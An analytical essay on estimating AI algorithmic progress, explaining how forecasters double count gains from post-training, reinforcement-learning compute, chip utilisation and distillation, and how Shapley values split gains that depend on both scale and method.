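Few estimates have appeared since Ho's essay of February 2026. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has no later title announcing a newer yearly rate. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four older estimates and got 0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He wanted a rate for inference, to estimate how much research AI systems could do with a fixed amount of computing power. He pooled the inference rate from *The Price of Progress*, the 2024 study of pre-training, a study of image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured gains that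 doesn't depend on the scale of training. Although the result is newer than Ho's guess, it isn't evidence that progress has slowed, because it contains no estimate of training efficiency for language models after 2023.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval or range | Contains post-training gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later recalculated as 1.5–64× | No |
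| Scher, lines | Training compute for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | Individual lines: 2× to 30,000× | Yes, but most post-training compute is left out |
| Scher, overall estimate | The same, combined with earlier studies | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Yes |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Training compute for a given capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× across model families | Yes, in part |
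| The same, regression | The same | 20× | 7–40× (95%) | Yes, in part |
| The same, lines | The same | 10× | 2–400× across lines | Yes, in part |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Algorithmic progress behind longer time horizons | 3× | 2–40× (95%) | Yes, in part |
| Anthropic | Post-training only | 3× | None given | Nothing else |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference cost of a given score, without hardware and competition effects | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) | Yes, after the cost of longer answers |
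| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Yes |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate for inference | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Through one of its four sources |

The figure 3 appears four times in the table, each time with a different meaning. Authors who cite these rates often drop the distinctions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of advanced AI, gives a single range of 3 to 60 times a year for the fall in training compute. The lower end comes from pre-training and the upper end from Scher's catch-up rate for finished models, so part of the range reflects a difference in what is being measured.

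*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10. The paper also cites a factor of 6 for algorithms, which would give about 22, but uses 3 to be conservative. If the 3 is the familiar pre-training rate, as seems likely, using it also excludes post-training gains from the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the stages, estimating that effective compute grows more than 10 times a year from pre-training and more than 30 times a year from all sources. This leaves a factor of about 3 for everything after pre-training, which is valid only if the pre-training figure contains no post-training gains.

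## How one improvement gets counted twice

Two accurate estimates can add up to a wrong total if both include the same gain. The most common case is a forecaster who estimates an efficiency rate from finished models, which already reflect unhobbling, and then adds unhobbling separately. Double counting can also happen with the compute used for reinforcement learning, engineering work on chips, and distilled models.

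### Adding unhobbling to a benchmark rate

An invented example illustrates the size of the error. Suppose AI models improve by 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute in three years, with one OOM each from more training compute, better pre-training, and reasoning training. For simplicity, also assume that reasoning training uses almost no compute and helps equally on every test.

A researcher compares the old and new models by their benchmark scores. Better pre-training and reasoning training both raise the scores, so a new model can match an old one with a hundredth of the training compute, and the researcher correctly reports an efficiency gain of 2 OOMs. A forecaster mistakes this for a gain from pre-training alone and adds 1 OOM for compute and 1 for unhobbling, although the 2 OOMs already include the unhobbling from reasoning training. The forecaster's total is 4 OOMs, equivalent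 to 10,000 times the compute, when the actual improvement is equivalent to 1,000 times.

| Efficiency figure used | Compute | Efficiency | Unhobbling added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pre-training alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (correct) |
| From benchmark scores | 1 | 2 | none | 3 (correct) |
| From benchmark scores | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (ten times too high) |
| From pre-training alone | 1 | 1 | none | 2 (ten times too low) |

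With real benchmarks, the overlap depends on the test. A forecaster's post, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates efficiency from MMLU, a knowledge test. The forecaster suspects the trend would be at least a bit faster on agent tests, because these better reflect advances in post-training. If so, adding unhobbling to a rate from agent tests would be a larger mistake than adding it to a rate from MMLU.

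The effect on a predicted date depends on what the forecaster does next. Suppose an ability requires 6 OOMs more effective compute than the original models had. After three years, 3 OOMs remain, which will take another three years at 1 OOM a year. A forecaster who has counted 4 OOMs so far thinks only 2 remain and, assuming the same 1 OOM a year, predicts the ability a year too early.

The error grows if the forecaster also calculates the growth rate from the wrong total. Four OOMs in three years is 1.33 a year, so the remaining 2 OOMs would take a year and a half. For an ability that requires 12 OOMs, the forecast would be six years when it should be nine.

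A forecaster can also mistake a one-time gain for a yearly one. If reasoning training was a single jump and nothing replaces it, progress in the example slows to two-thirds of an OOM a year, and the last 3 OOMs take four and a half years. The evidence on whether the gain was one-time is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found signs of faster progress on three of four measures. The best fit was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that for other models. Extending the steeper trend is reasonable, but the jump belongs in the forecast only once. Companies also began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the data can't show how much of the jump or the steeper trend came from a better method.

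### Reinforcement learning as compute and as unhobbling

The example assumed that reasoning training uses almost no compute. In practice, a full count of training compute includes reasoning training, so the compute entry already contains part of its effect. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build language models, reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million hours of chip time, or 17% of the total. Adding that to the other 83% multiplied the total by 1.2, or 0.08 OOM.

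Suppose the training had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10, which leaves out the compute spent on the training itself. A forecaster who multiplies the full 10 by a compute total that has already risen 1.2-fold gets 12. To avoid this, the forecaster has to divide:

gain left for unhobbling = CEG / (total compute / compute without reinforcement learning)

Here that gives 8.3 instead of 10. The correction is small, but it grows with the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning. If a company used nine times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for everything else, total compute would be 10 times as large, and after the correction none of a CEG of 10 would count as unhobbling.

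Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that companies were spending so little on reinforcement learning that an increase from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that they were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions or billions. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. An extra $0.9 million hardly changes a total of that size, so nearly all of the early gain came from the method. Once reinforcement learning costs hundreds of millions, much of the improvement comes from compute, and a forecaster who still records all of it as unhobbling counts that compute twice.

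The compute entry also has to reflect how much compute companies actually used. In September 2025, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who assumed that compute had kept rising on trend, and then added GPT-5's post-training as unhobbling, would have credited the model with compute that OpenAI never used.

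### Chip engineering and Amodei's fourfold rate

Training compute depends on the number of chips, their top speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Engineers work hard to keep utilisation high, and forecasters can easily count that work under both algorithms and compute.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suspects that this explains Amodei's well-known estimate. Amodei calls an idea that makes training cheaper a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, a company can reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says the leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. A 2020 paper by his team put the combined effect at 1.68-fold a year, and Amodei guesses it is now about fourfold.

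#### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes found the figure baffling. Amodei had worked on transformer models for at least seven years, and a fourfold gain in each of those years would compound to about 16,000-fold. After commenters objected, Byrnes lowered this to at least 3,000-fold, which he still considers nuts. He estimates that better learning algorithms contributed less than tenfold. He doubts that methods for handling longer contexts contributed another hundredfold, although he can't rule it out.

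If neither those nor better data fill the gap, what remains is engineering for particular chips. Because such work has a ceiling, its gains can't keep multiplying for years, so if they make up much of the 3,000, Byrnes thinks a lot of them must be double-counted. He gives two hypothetical examples:

- Anthropic trains a model at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.
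- Anthropic buys a new chip that can calculate with less precise numbers. Its staff adapt the training method so that the model hardly suffers, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might call this an algorithmic gain too, although an outsider would attribute it to better hardware.

The first case leads to double counting if the compute figure already includes the engineers' improvement. If Anthropic doubled its chips, it has twice the compute once utilisation is back at 60%. Multiplying that 2 by the engineers' 1.5 gives 3, which is too high. A forecaster could instead enter the compute available at 40% utilisation, which is 1.33 times the original amount, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives the correct 2. Byrnes prefers to count the whole utilisation gain as compute rather than algorithmic progress, which is simpler because outsiders usually estimate the compute that a run actually used.

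Byrnes admits that his reading is a guess. He says it is the only way he could get everything to fit together, but he is still confused and asks for better explanations. He also finds it odd to be lecturing Amodei, who knows far more than he does about training language models.

#### The commenters' replies

Several commenters disputed the 16,000, pointing out that Amodei had estimated the current rate rather than the average over seven years. Byrnes replied that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements to find. One commenter answered that many more researchers now work on the problem, and another thought that progress had become considerably faster.

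Amodei's essay supports the commenters. It refers to cost decreases "like those that happened in 2023 and 2024" and doesn't claim the same rate for earlier years. Five years at 1.68-fold a year and two at fourfold come to about 210-fold, far below Byrnes's minimum of 3,000. Byrnes also argues for that minimum on the grounds that three of Amodei's very large multipliers would already make 1,000. But Amodei doesn't say how many such multipliers there have been, or whether their effects multiply in full when a company combines them.

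Another commenter, who wrote most of the reply with Claude, listed the utilisation of large training runs:

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. The commenter was objecting to an earlier version of the post, which had put these optimisations at up to 20-fold. Byrnes then rewrote that part. The table fits his revised argument, because it suggests that engineers have mostly been making up for the difficulty of running larger clusters. It can't show whether Amodei counts their work as algorithmic progress.

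Two other replies concern what else the fourfold rate includes. One commenter had always assumed that compute multipliers cover better data, which would make a large total easier to believe. Byrnes doubts that they cover data because of Amodei's wording, though he allows for the possibility in the post. Another commenter confirmed that the rate excludes reasoning training, which Amodei discusses separately as a change of paradigm. A forecaster can therefore add reasoning training to the fourfold rate without counting it twice.

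#### A rate in dollars

Amodei's fourfold rate seems to measure how quickly the dollar cost of a given model falls, deliberately including cheaper chips. He lists new generations of hardware among the things that make a given result cheaper, and he notes that the 1.68-fold rate excludes hardware. This is a simpler explanation than engineers recovering lost utilisation.

If so, the rate itself contains no double counting, but it is easy to misuse. A forecaster can safely multiply it by the growth in spending, but multiplying it by the growth in training compute counts cheaper chips twice, because they are one reason that compute has grown. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute a dollar buys rises by 30% a year. Dividing that out of Amodei's rate leaves about 3.1-fold a year. Over four years, counting the 30% twice would inflate a forecast by a factor of 2.9, or nearly half an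 OOM.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an older forecasting tool, avoids the problem by calculating in two steps. It first combines investment with hardware price-performance to get the number of operations a developer can afford, then adjusts that number for algorithmic progress. This counts each cause once, although a user who entered Amodei's fourfold rate in the second step would reintroduce the double counting. The line between the steps is still partly a convention. As one of Byrnes's commenters said, engineers have to rework their software for every new chip, which makes it very hard to say how much of the gain is due to the chip.

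### Distilled models and their teachers

With distillation, one large training run can be counted as both compute growth and an efficiency gain. A company uses a lot of compute to train a large model, which raises the trend in training compute. It then uses that model to teach a smaller one, which performs unusually well for the little compute used to train it directly. A researcher who leaves out the teacher's compute records an efficiency gain. A forecaster who adds that gain to the growth in training compute has counted the large run once as compute and again through its effect on the small model.

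Byrnes argued that distillation can keep raising measured efficiency without any change in the method, because the teacher models improve. A commenter on Byrnes's post had objected that distillation is a single invention and should raise measured efficiency only once, since small models now improve in step with the large ones they learn from. In Byrnes's hypothetical case, one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion weights, and another distils the later Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models could score the same because the second had a better teacher, and the size needed for that score would then have fallen 2.5-fold. The commenter accepted this argument for a fixed size of model. If Anthropic made the later teacher better partly by training it with more compute, that compute is responsible for part of the 2.5-fold reduction.

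Including the teacher's compute raises the problem of how to share it out. In another invented example, a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and 10²⁵ on a small model that is as good as one trained directly with 5 × 10²⁵:

- Leaving out the teacher gives a fivefold efficiency gain.
- Including the whole teacher brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, more than twice the cost of training the model directly.
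- Dividing the teacher's cost among ten small models brings the total to 2 × 10²⁵ for each, which is a 2.5-fold gain.

All three answers are defensible for some purpose. A company that already has the teacher can ignore the compute used to train it when deciding whether to train another small model. But a forecaster adding up progress across the industry has to account for that compute, because it is already included in the compute entry.

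Data that one model generates for another creates the same difficulty. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, for example, gives reinforcement learning a 17% share of a total that excludes the compute used to generate training data beforehand. The problem can also affect larger models. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

Some forecasters try to exclude distilled models. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* uses Alibaba's Qwen models up to version 2.5, whose papers and blog posts don't mention distillation, and excludes Qwen 3, for which Alibaba does mention it. Scher's estimate of a roughly 46-fold yearly saving came from comparing a Qwen 2.5 model with a Qwen 3 model, so distillation may have raised it. Distillation probably doesn't explain the whole saving, because the base versions of the two models were also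 close, though data written by other models could have helped in pre-training too.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs for GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it isn't counted twice there. His efficiency rate comes from studies of image recognition and text prediction, which include no gains from RLHF, chain-of-thought or tools. A reader could therefore add a figure for unhobbling to his total without counting those gains twice.

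The supporting evidence in *Situational Awareness* separates efficiency from unhobbling less clearly, because it consists partly of prices for finished models. OpenAI's prices for models at GPT-4's level fell by a factor of 4 to 6 in about a year. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less than the original GPT-4, for results between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or slightly better. All of these models had been through post-training, so better post-training may have helped the cheaper ones perform as well as they did. The price difference between Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4 is 1.8 or 1.9 OOMs, more than three times the yearly rate that Aschenbrenner uses. He cites these prices only to argue that progress has been fast. If he had taken his efficiency figure from them, adding unhobbling would have counted some of the gain twice.

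His claim that algorithmic progress as a whole may account for most of the current trend also holds up. Compute and efficiency each contribute 0.5 OOM a year, so any gain from unhobbling raises the algorithmic share above half.

The forecast to 2027 is more exposed to double counting. Aschenbrenner expects 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, and some of that may have to come from reinforcement learning, one of his ways around the shortage of internet text. Reasoning training is this sort of reinforcement learning. If it supplies part of the 2 OOMs, a forecaster can't count that part again in the step from chatbot to agent. Aschenbrenner's total of 5 OOMs avoids this problem because he puts no number on that step. But a reader who adds his estimate of 3 OOMs for longer thinking, to get 8, would first need to decide whether the 5 already includes the training that makes longer thinking useful.

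### Forecasting models with one term for software

Most recent forecasts don't add unhobbling to a benchmark rate, because they have no separate term for it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) attributes progress to two causes, better algorithms and more compute for training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also use two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the length of task that AI agents can complete depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. Those two terms already include any post-training gains that lengthen the tasks, so the model can't count the gains again as a third term.

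AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, predicts when AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company, and then how quickly AI could take over the rest of AI research. The model combines training compute with a single measure of software, and treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding, the forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend. METR measures finished agents, so the trend already includes gains from post-training and scaffolds.

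Calibrating the forecast to this trend gives it some protection from double counting. Suppose, as an invented case, that time horizons double three times a year while compute grows by 0.5 OOM and software by 1 OOM. Each OOM of effective compute then buys two doublings. A forecaster who counts half an OOM of unhobbling twice enters 1.5 for software and concludes that each OOM buys only 1.5 doublings. The two mistakes cancel, and the forecaster still predicts three doublings a year for as long as both trends continue. The protection disappears if one of them changes:

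| Software growth entered | Effective compute growth | Doublings per OOM | Yearly doublings if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM (correct) | 1.5 OOMs | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 OOMs (unhobbling counted twice) | 2 OOMs | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 OOM (post-training left out) | 1 OOM | 3 | 1.5 |

AI Futures Project thinks there is a significant chance that growth in compute, labour and other inputs will slow, which is when a wrong split would distort the forecast. The split also affects the model's estimate of how much faster software would improve if AI did the research. If some of the growth in time horizons came from longer and more expensive answers, the model would count that growth as the result of research that AI could speed up.

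Forecasts with an independent target don't have this protection. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, two earlier models that the AI Futures Project describes, also multiply training compute by software efficiency, but they base the compute needed for AGI on the human brain. Overstating past progress doesn't move that target, so an OOM counted twice brings the date forward in full, as in the first invented example. The Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With newer, faster figures for compute and algorithms, its medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If such a model is updated with a rate measured from finished models, adding anything for unhobbling would count it twice.

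In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it changed how it models the automation of AI research. In the simplest case, counting an order of magnitude twice produces a smaller error than that, but it is easier to avoid.

### Leaving post-training out

A forecaster trying to avoid double counting may make the opposite mistake and use only a pre-training rate. In the first invented example, this gives 2 OOMs of progress instead of 3, so 4 of the 6 OOMs appear to remain. The forecaster then predicts the ability one year too late if they assume progress of 1 OOM a year, or three years too late if they use the rate implied by the wrong total, two-thirds of an OOM a year.

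Research on whether AI could rapidly improve itself seems to contain this error. The studies estimate the returns to software research, or how many times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress could keep accelerating without more compute. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's objection that these estimates rely on his 2024 study, which found that pre-training efficiency grows threefold a year. Ho now prefers a tenfold rate for all training, and he expects the change to raise the estimated returns several-fold. By his definition of returns, the increase is closer to twofold, since tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings and threefold growth is 1.6. A twofold increase could still lift an estimate of 0.6 above 1.

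Post-training may not explain all of the difference between the two rates, because Ho thinks progress may also have sped up in recent years. He adds that the same studies ignore gains that depend on larger training runs, which would lower the returns.

The choice of rate also matters when forecasters convert progress into years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that software could become 6 to 16 OOMs more efficient before reaching its limits. They equate this to 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the rate at more than 30-fold a year when post-training is included. If the 6 to 16 OOMs include post-training gains, they should be converted at this faster rate, which gives about 4 to 11 years of recent progress.

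## Dividing gains that depend on both scale and method

A forecaster can count every gain exactly once and still have no single correct way to divide the total between scale and method. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. When a developer adopts such a method and also trains a larger model, part of the improvement depends on both changes, and subtraction can't determine how much of that part to attribute to each.

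### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

The 2024 study of pre-training by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible. They tested one component at a time, a method called ablation, on a transformer with only 3.6 million weights.

Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which transforms signals inside the network, improved it by 1.17. Changing the schedule for the training step size made a difference of less than 5%. Together, all the innovations tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and an estimate based on other research puts the untested ones at less than another 10-fold. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

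They found much of it by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, they fitted a curve relating prediction error to training compute *C*:

error − 1.9 = *A* / *C*^α

The 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which is how fast the rest of the error falls with compute, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute *C*. The transformer's compute advantage grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

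In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the transformer's measured advantage was 6.3-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A revised version gives about 8-fold and 29-fold. A modern transformer and one built roughly as in 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so the later refinements to the transformer gave about the same advantage at every scale in the experiments.

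The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between more weights and more training text. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the developer would use about 3.2 times as much of each. The two rules give similar models at moderate budgets and increasingly different ones at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the reduction in compute from switching to the Chinchilla rule, which gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³.

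The first version of the paper extended both effects to the training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, of which 2,700 came from these two changes. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360, and most of it still comes from the same two changes.

### Who gets the credit for a growing advantage

The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing after developers adopted it because they kept training larger models. In August 2026, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used the first version's figures to show the size of this effect. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in training compute, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ratio is about 138, or 2.1 of the total 4.3 OOMs, so roughly half the gain in OOMs required both the new methods and the larger training runs.

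A study that fits a yearly rate to past models assigns all of this to algorithms. Someone asking what would have happened without larger training runs would assign the 2.1 OOMs to compute. Both answers are reasonable because they address different questions.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Each model in the series has more training compute than the last but no new method. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore extend a steady trend in algorithmic progress through years in which no one invents a new method.

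### How secure the result is

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusion covers runs of up to about 10²³ FLOP. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". At a factor of 2.4 per order of magnitude, the transformer's advantage grows about 90-fold over five orders of magnitude, so most of it comes from untested scales. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

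The LSTM baseline may also be poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues lowered one LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. If other settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the real exponents are closer together. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, which left little room to search for such settings.

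Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but in other earlier studies, changing the design or optimiser barely affected the scaling exponent. Their own estimate may be too low in one respect, because they assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts. Forethought points to two later papers, one putting that gain at about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These figures conflict, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

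Some methods work less well at large scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped at small compute budgets but became useless with enough compute. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho doubts that dependence on scale explains the most recent progress, because models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

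Six months before Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Epoch AI's newsletter published *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), which describes another set of small-scale tests. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago ran them for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. The team calls a method compute-independent if it already helps at small scale, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. Three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no gain in training. For the transformer, Josephson relies on published estimates of a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

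The tests support the finding that well-known improvements add up to little in a small model. They can't establish his suggestion that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of past gains, because they used one size of model, and researchers can detect dependence on scale only by comparing sizes. FlashAttention, one of the three compute-independent methods, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, according to Gundlach and colleagues, so the 3.5 may not be purely a saving in FLOP.

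### Two orders of subtraction

An invented example shows what happens when a forecaster tries to divide a joint gain. Suppose a developer tests a small and a large model, each with an old and a new method:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 10% |
| Large model | 25% | 40% |

Scale alone adds 20 points and the method alone adds 5. Together they add 35, which is 10 more than the sum.

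If the forecaster introduces the method first, the method gets 5 points and scale gets the other 30. If scale comes first, it gets 20 points and the method gets 15. Either order gives the correct total of 35. But adding the method's effect on large models to the effect of scale on models that already use the method gives 15 + 30 = 45, which double-counts the 10 points that require both changes. Measuring each change by itself gives 5 + 20 = 25, which leaves those 10 points out.

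One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for games in which players earn a reward together and have to share it. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. With two causes, the calculation is short:

credit for the method = (5 + 15) / 2 = 10

credit for scale = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25

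*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The credits add up to the total, causes with equal contributions get equal credit, and a cause that contributes nothing gets none.

A division that meets these conditions is fair, but it doesn't predict how much the method will add to a particular model. In the example, the method adds 5 points to a small model and 15 to a large one, so the division credits it with the average of 10, a gain that no experiment in the example would show. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing needs to know how much new methods would add at the current model size, and the average doesn't provide that.

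The result also depends on how many causes the forecaster names. Suppose "scale" means both more weights and more training text, and the extra 10 points appear only when both increase and the developer uses the new method. If the forecaster counts weights and text as separate causes, each of the three causes gets a third of the 10 points instead of half, so the method's credit falls from 10 to 8.3 although no score has changed. Splitting AI progress into three parts instead of two can shift credit in the same way.

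Whether a joint gain exists can depend on the units. In the example, the new method raises the small model's odds of a correct answer from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of 2.1, and the large model's from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of 2.0. In odds, the method helps both models about equally and the order hardly matters. The 10 extra points come from measuring in percentages, where the same improvement in odds adds fewer points near zero. Compute-equivalent gains avoid this problem because two models with equal percentages also have equal odds. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is a difference in compute, so expressing the error in other units can't remove it.

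### Shapley values for image models

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to divide improvements on ImageNet among algorithms, compute and data. Their fitted equation includes training compute, the number of training images, and the year, which stands for the quality of algorithms. To compare two models, they changed these inputs one at a time from the old value to the new and averaged each input's predicted gain over all six possible orders.

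| Older and newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | unchanged |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across eleven pairs of models, the share for algorithms ranged from 25% to about 70%, and the share for compute from about 30% to 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the two were roughly equally important, with algorithms mattering more in the early years. Using log-odds instead of percentages changed the shares by less than 3 points.

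The weakness is in the steps between the two models. Nobody trained a network with the methods of 2012 and the compute of ViT-e, so its score comes from the equation, which assumes that a year of better algorithms is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Averaging over the orders can therefore account for accuracy flattening near its maximum, but not for methods that help only in large models. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that such methods exist, and mention a miniature Vision Transformer that performed badly with only as much compute as a network from 1989.

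### Unhobbling in small and large models

If unhobbling releases abilities that a model gained in pre-training, its effect should depend on how much pre-training there was, because a larger model has more abilities to release. Under this definition, part of the gain seems to belong to scale and unhobbling jointly.

OpenAI's published scores for InstructGPT allow a real version of the invented example, because they cover two sizes of GPT-3 with and without RLHF:

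| Test | Effect of RLHF, 1.3 billion weights | Effect of RLHF, 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | +9.2 | +43.8 |
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | +2.6 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −12.3 |

On TruthfulQA, the larger size alone added 5.8 points, and size and RLHF together added 49.6. RLHF gets credit for 9.2 points if it is counted before size and 43.8 if it is counted after, with a Shapley value of 26.5. Measuring in odds doesn't remove the joint gain this time, because RLHF multiplied the odds of a good answer by 1.7 in the small model and 6.6 in the large one.

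The other tests don't follow the same pattern, and on DROP, RLHF lowered the large model's score more than the small model's. RLHF can also help small models, as human ratings of the smallest InstructGPT showed. How much the effect of RLHF depends on scale varies with the task.

Reasoning training is likely to work poorly in small models because they succeed less often, and a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. With eight attempts per problem, a model that is right 10% of the time succeeds at least once on 57% of problems, while one that is right 0.1% of the time does so on only 0.8%. Easier problems would help the weaker model but teach it less about hard ones.

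Forethought adds that, in several studies, small models levelled off far below larger ones under this training. It thinks strong dependence on scale is rather likely but says there is "nothing conclusive". Ho similarly writes in a note to his essay that RLHF and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even though people could have had the ideas then.

Chain-of-thought prompting may depend on scale for a related reason, since building on earlier steps helps little if those steps are usually wrong. This is an inference from how the technique works, though, because the small-scale tests that Josephson describes left out chain-of-thought, RLHF and other post-training.

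If these techniques depend on scale, a compute-equivalent gain measured on one model may not hold for models of other sizes. The estimate of about 10 for o1, for example, applies to reasoning training in a model roughly the size of GPT-4o. The same training might be worth almost nothing in a much smaller model and more than 10 in a larger one.

### An experiment with four models

To measure the joint gain directly, a researcher needs to test a small and a large base model from the same family, each with and without the technique. The joint gain is the technique's effect on the large model minus its effect on the small one. In the invented example, that is 15 − 5, or 10 points.

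The comparison also has to hold inference compute fixed, so that longer answers don't inflate the effect of reasoning training. Models without the training should get the same number of operations per problem, which they could use for majority voting. The results are harder to interpret if the budget is also the same across model sizes. If the large model has ten times as many weights and uses all of them for every token, the small one can write about ten times as many tokens with the same number of operations. A researcher could report results both with equal compute within each size and with equal compute across all sizes.

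Measuring the joint gain requires at least four scores, and it combines the errors of all four. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the joint gain has a standard error of 4 points. Converting the result into training compute requires a curve for each method, which takes more than two model sizes. The researcher would also have to decide how much reinforcement learning each model gets, for example by setting it to the same share of each model's pre-training compute.

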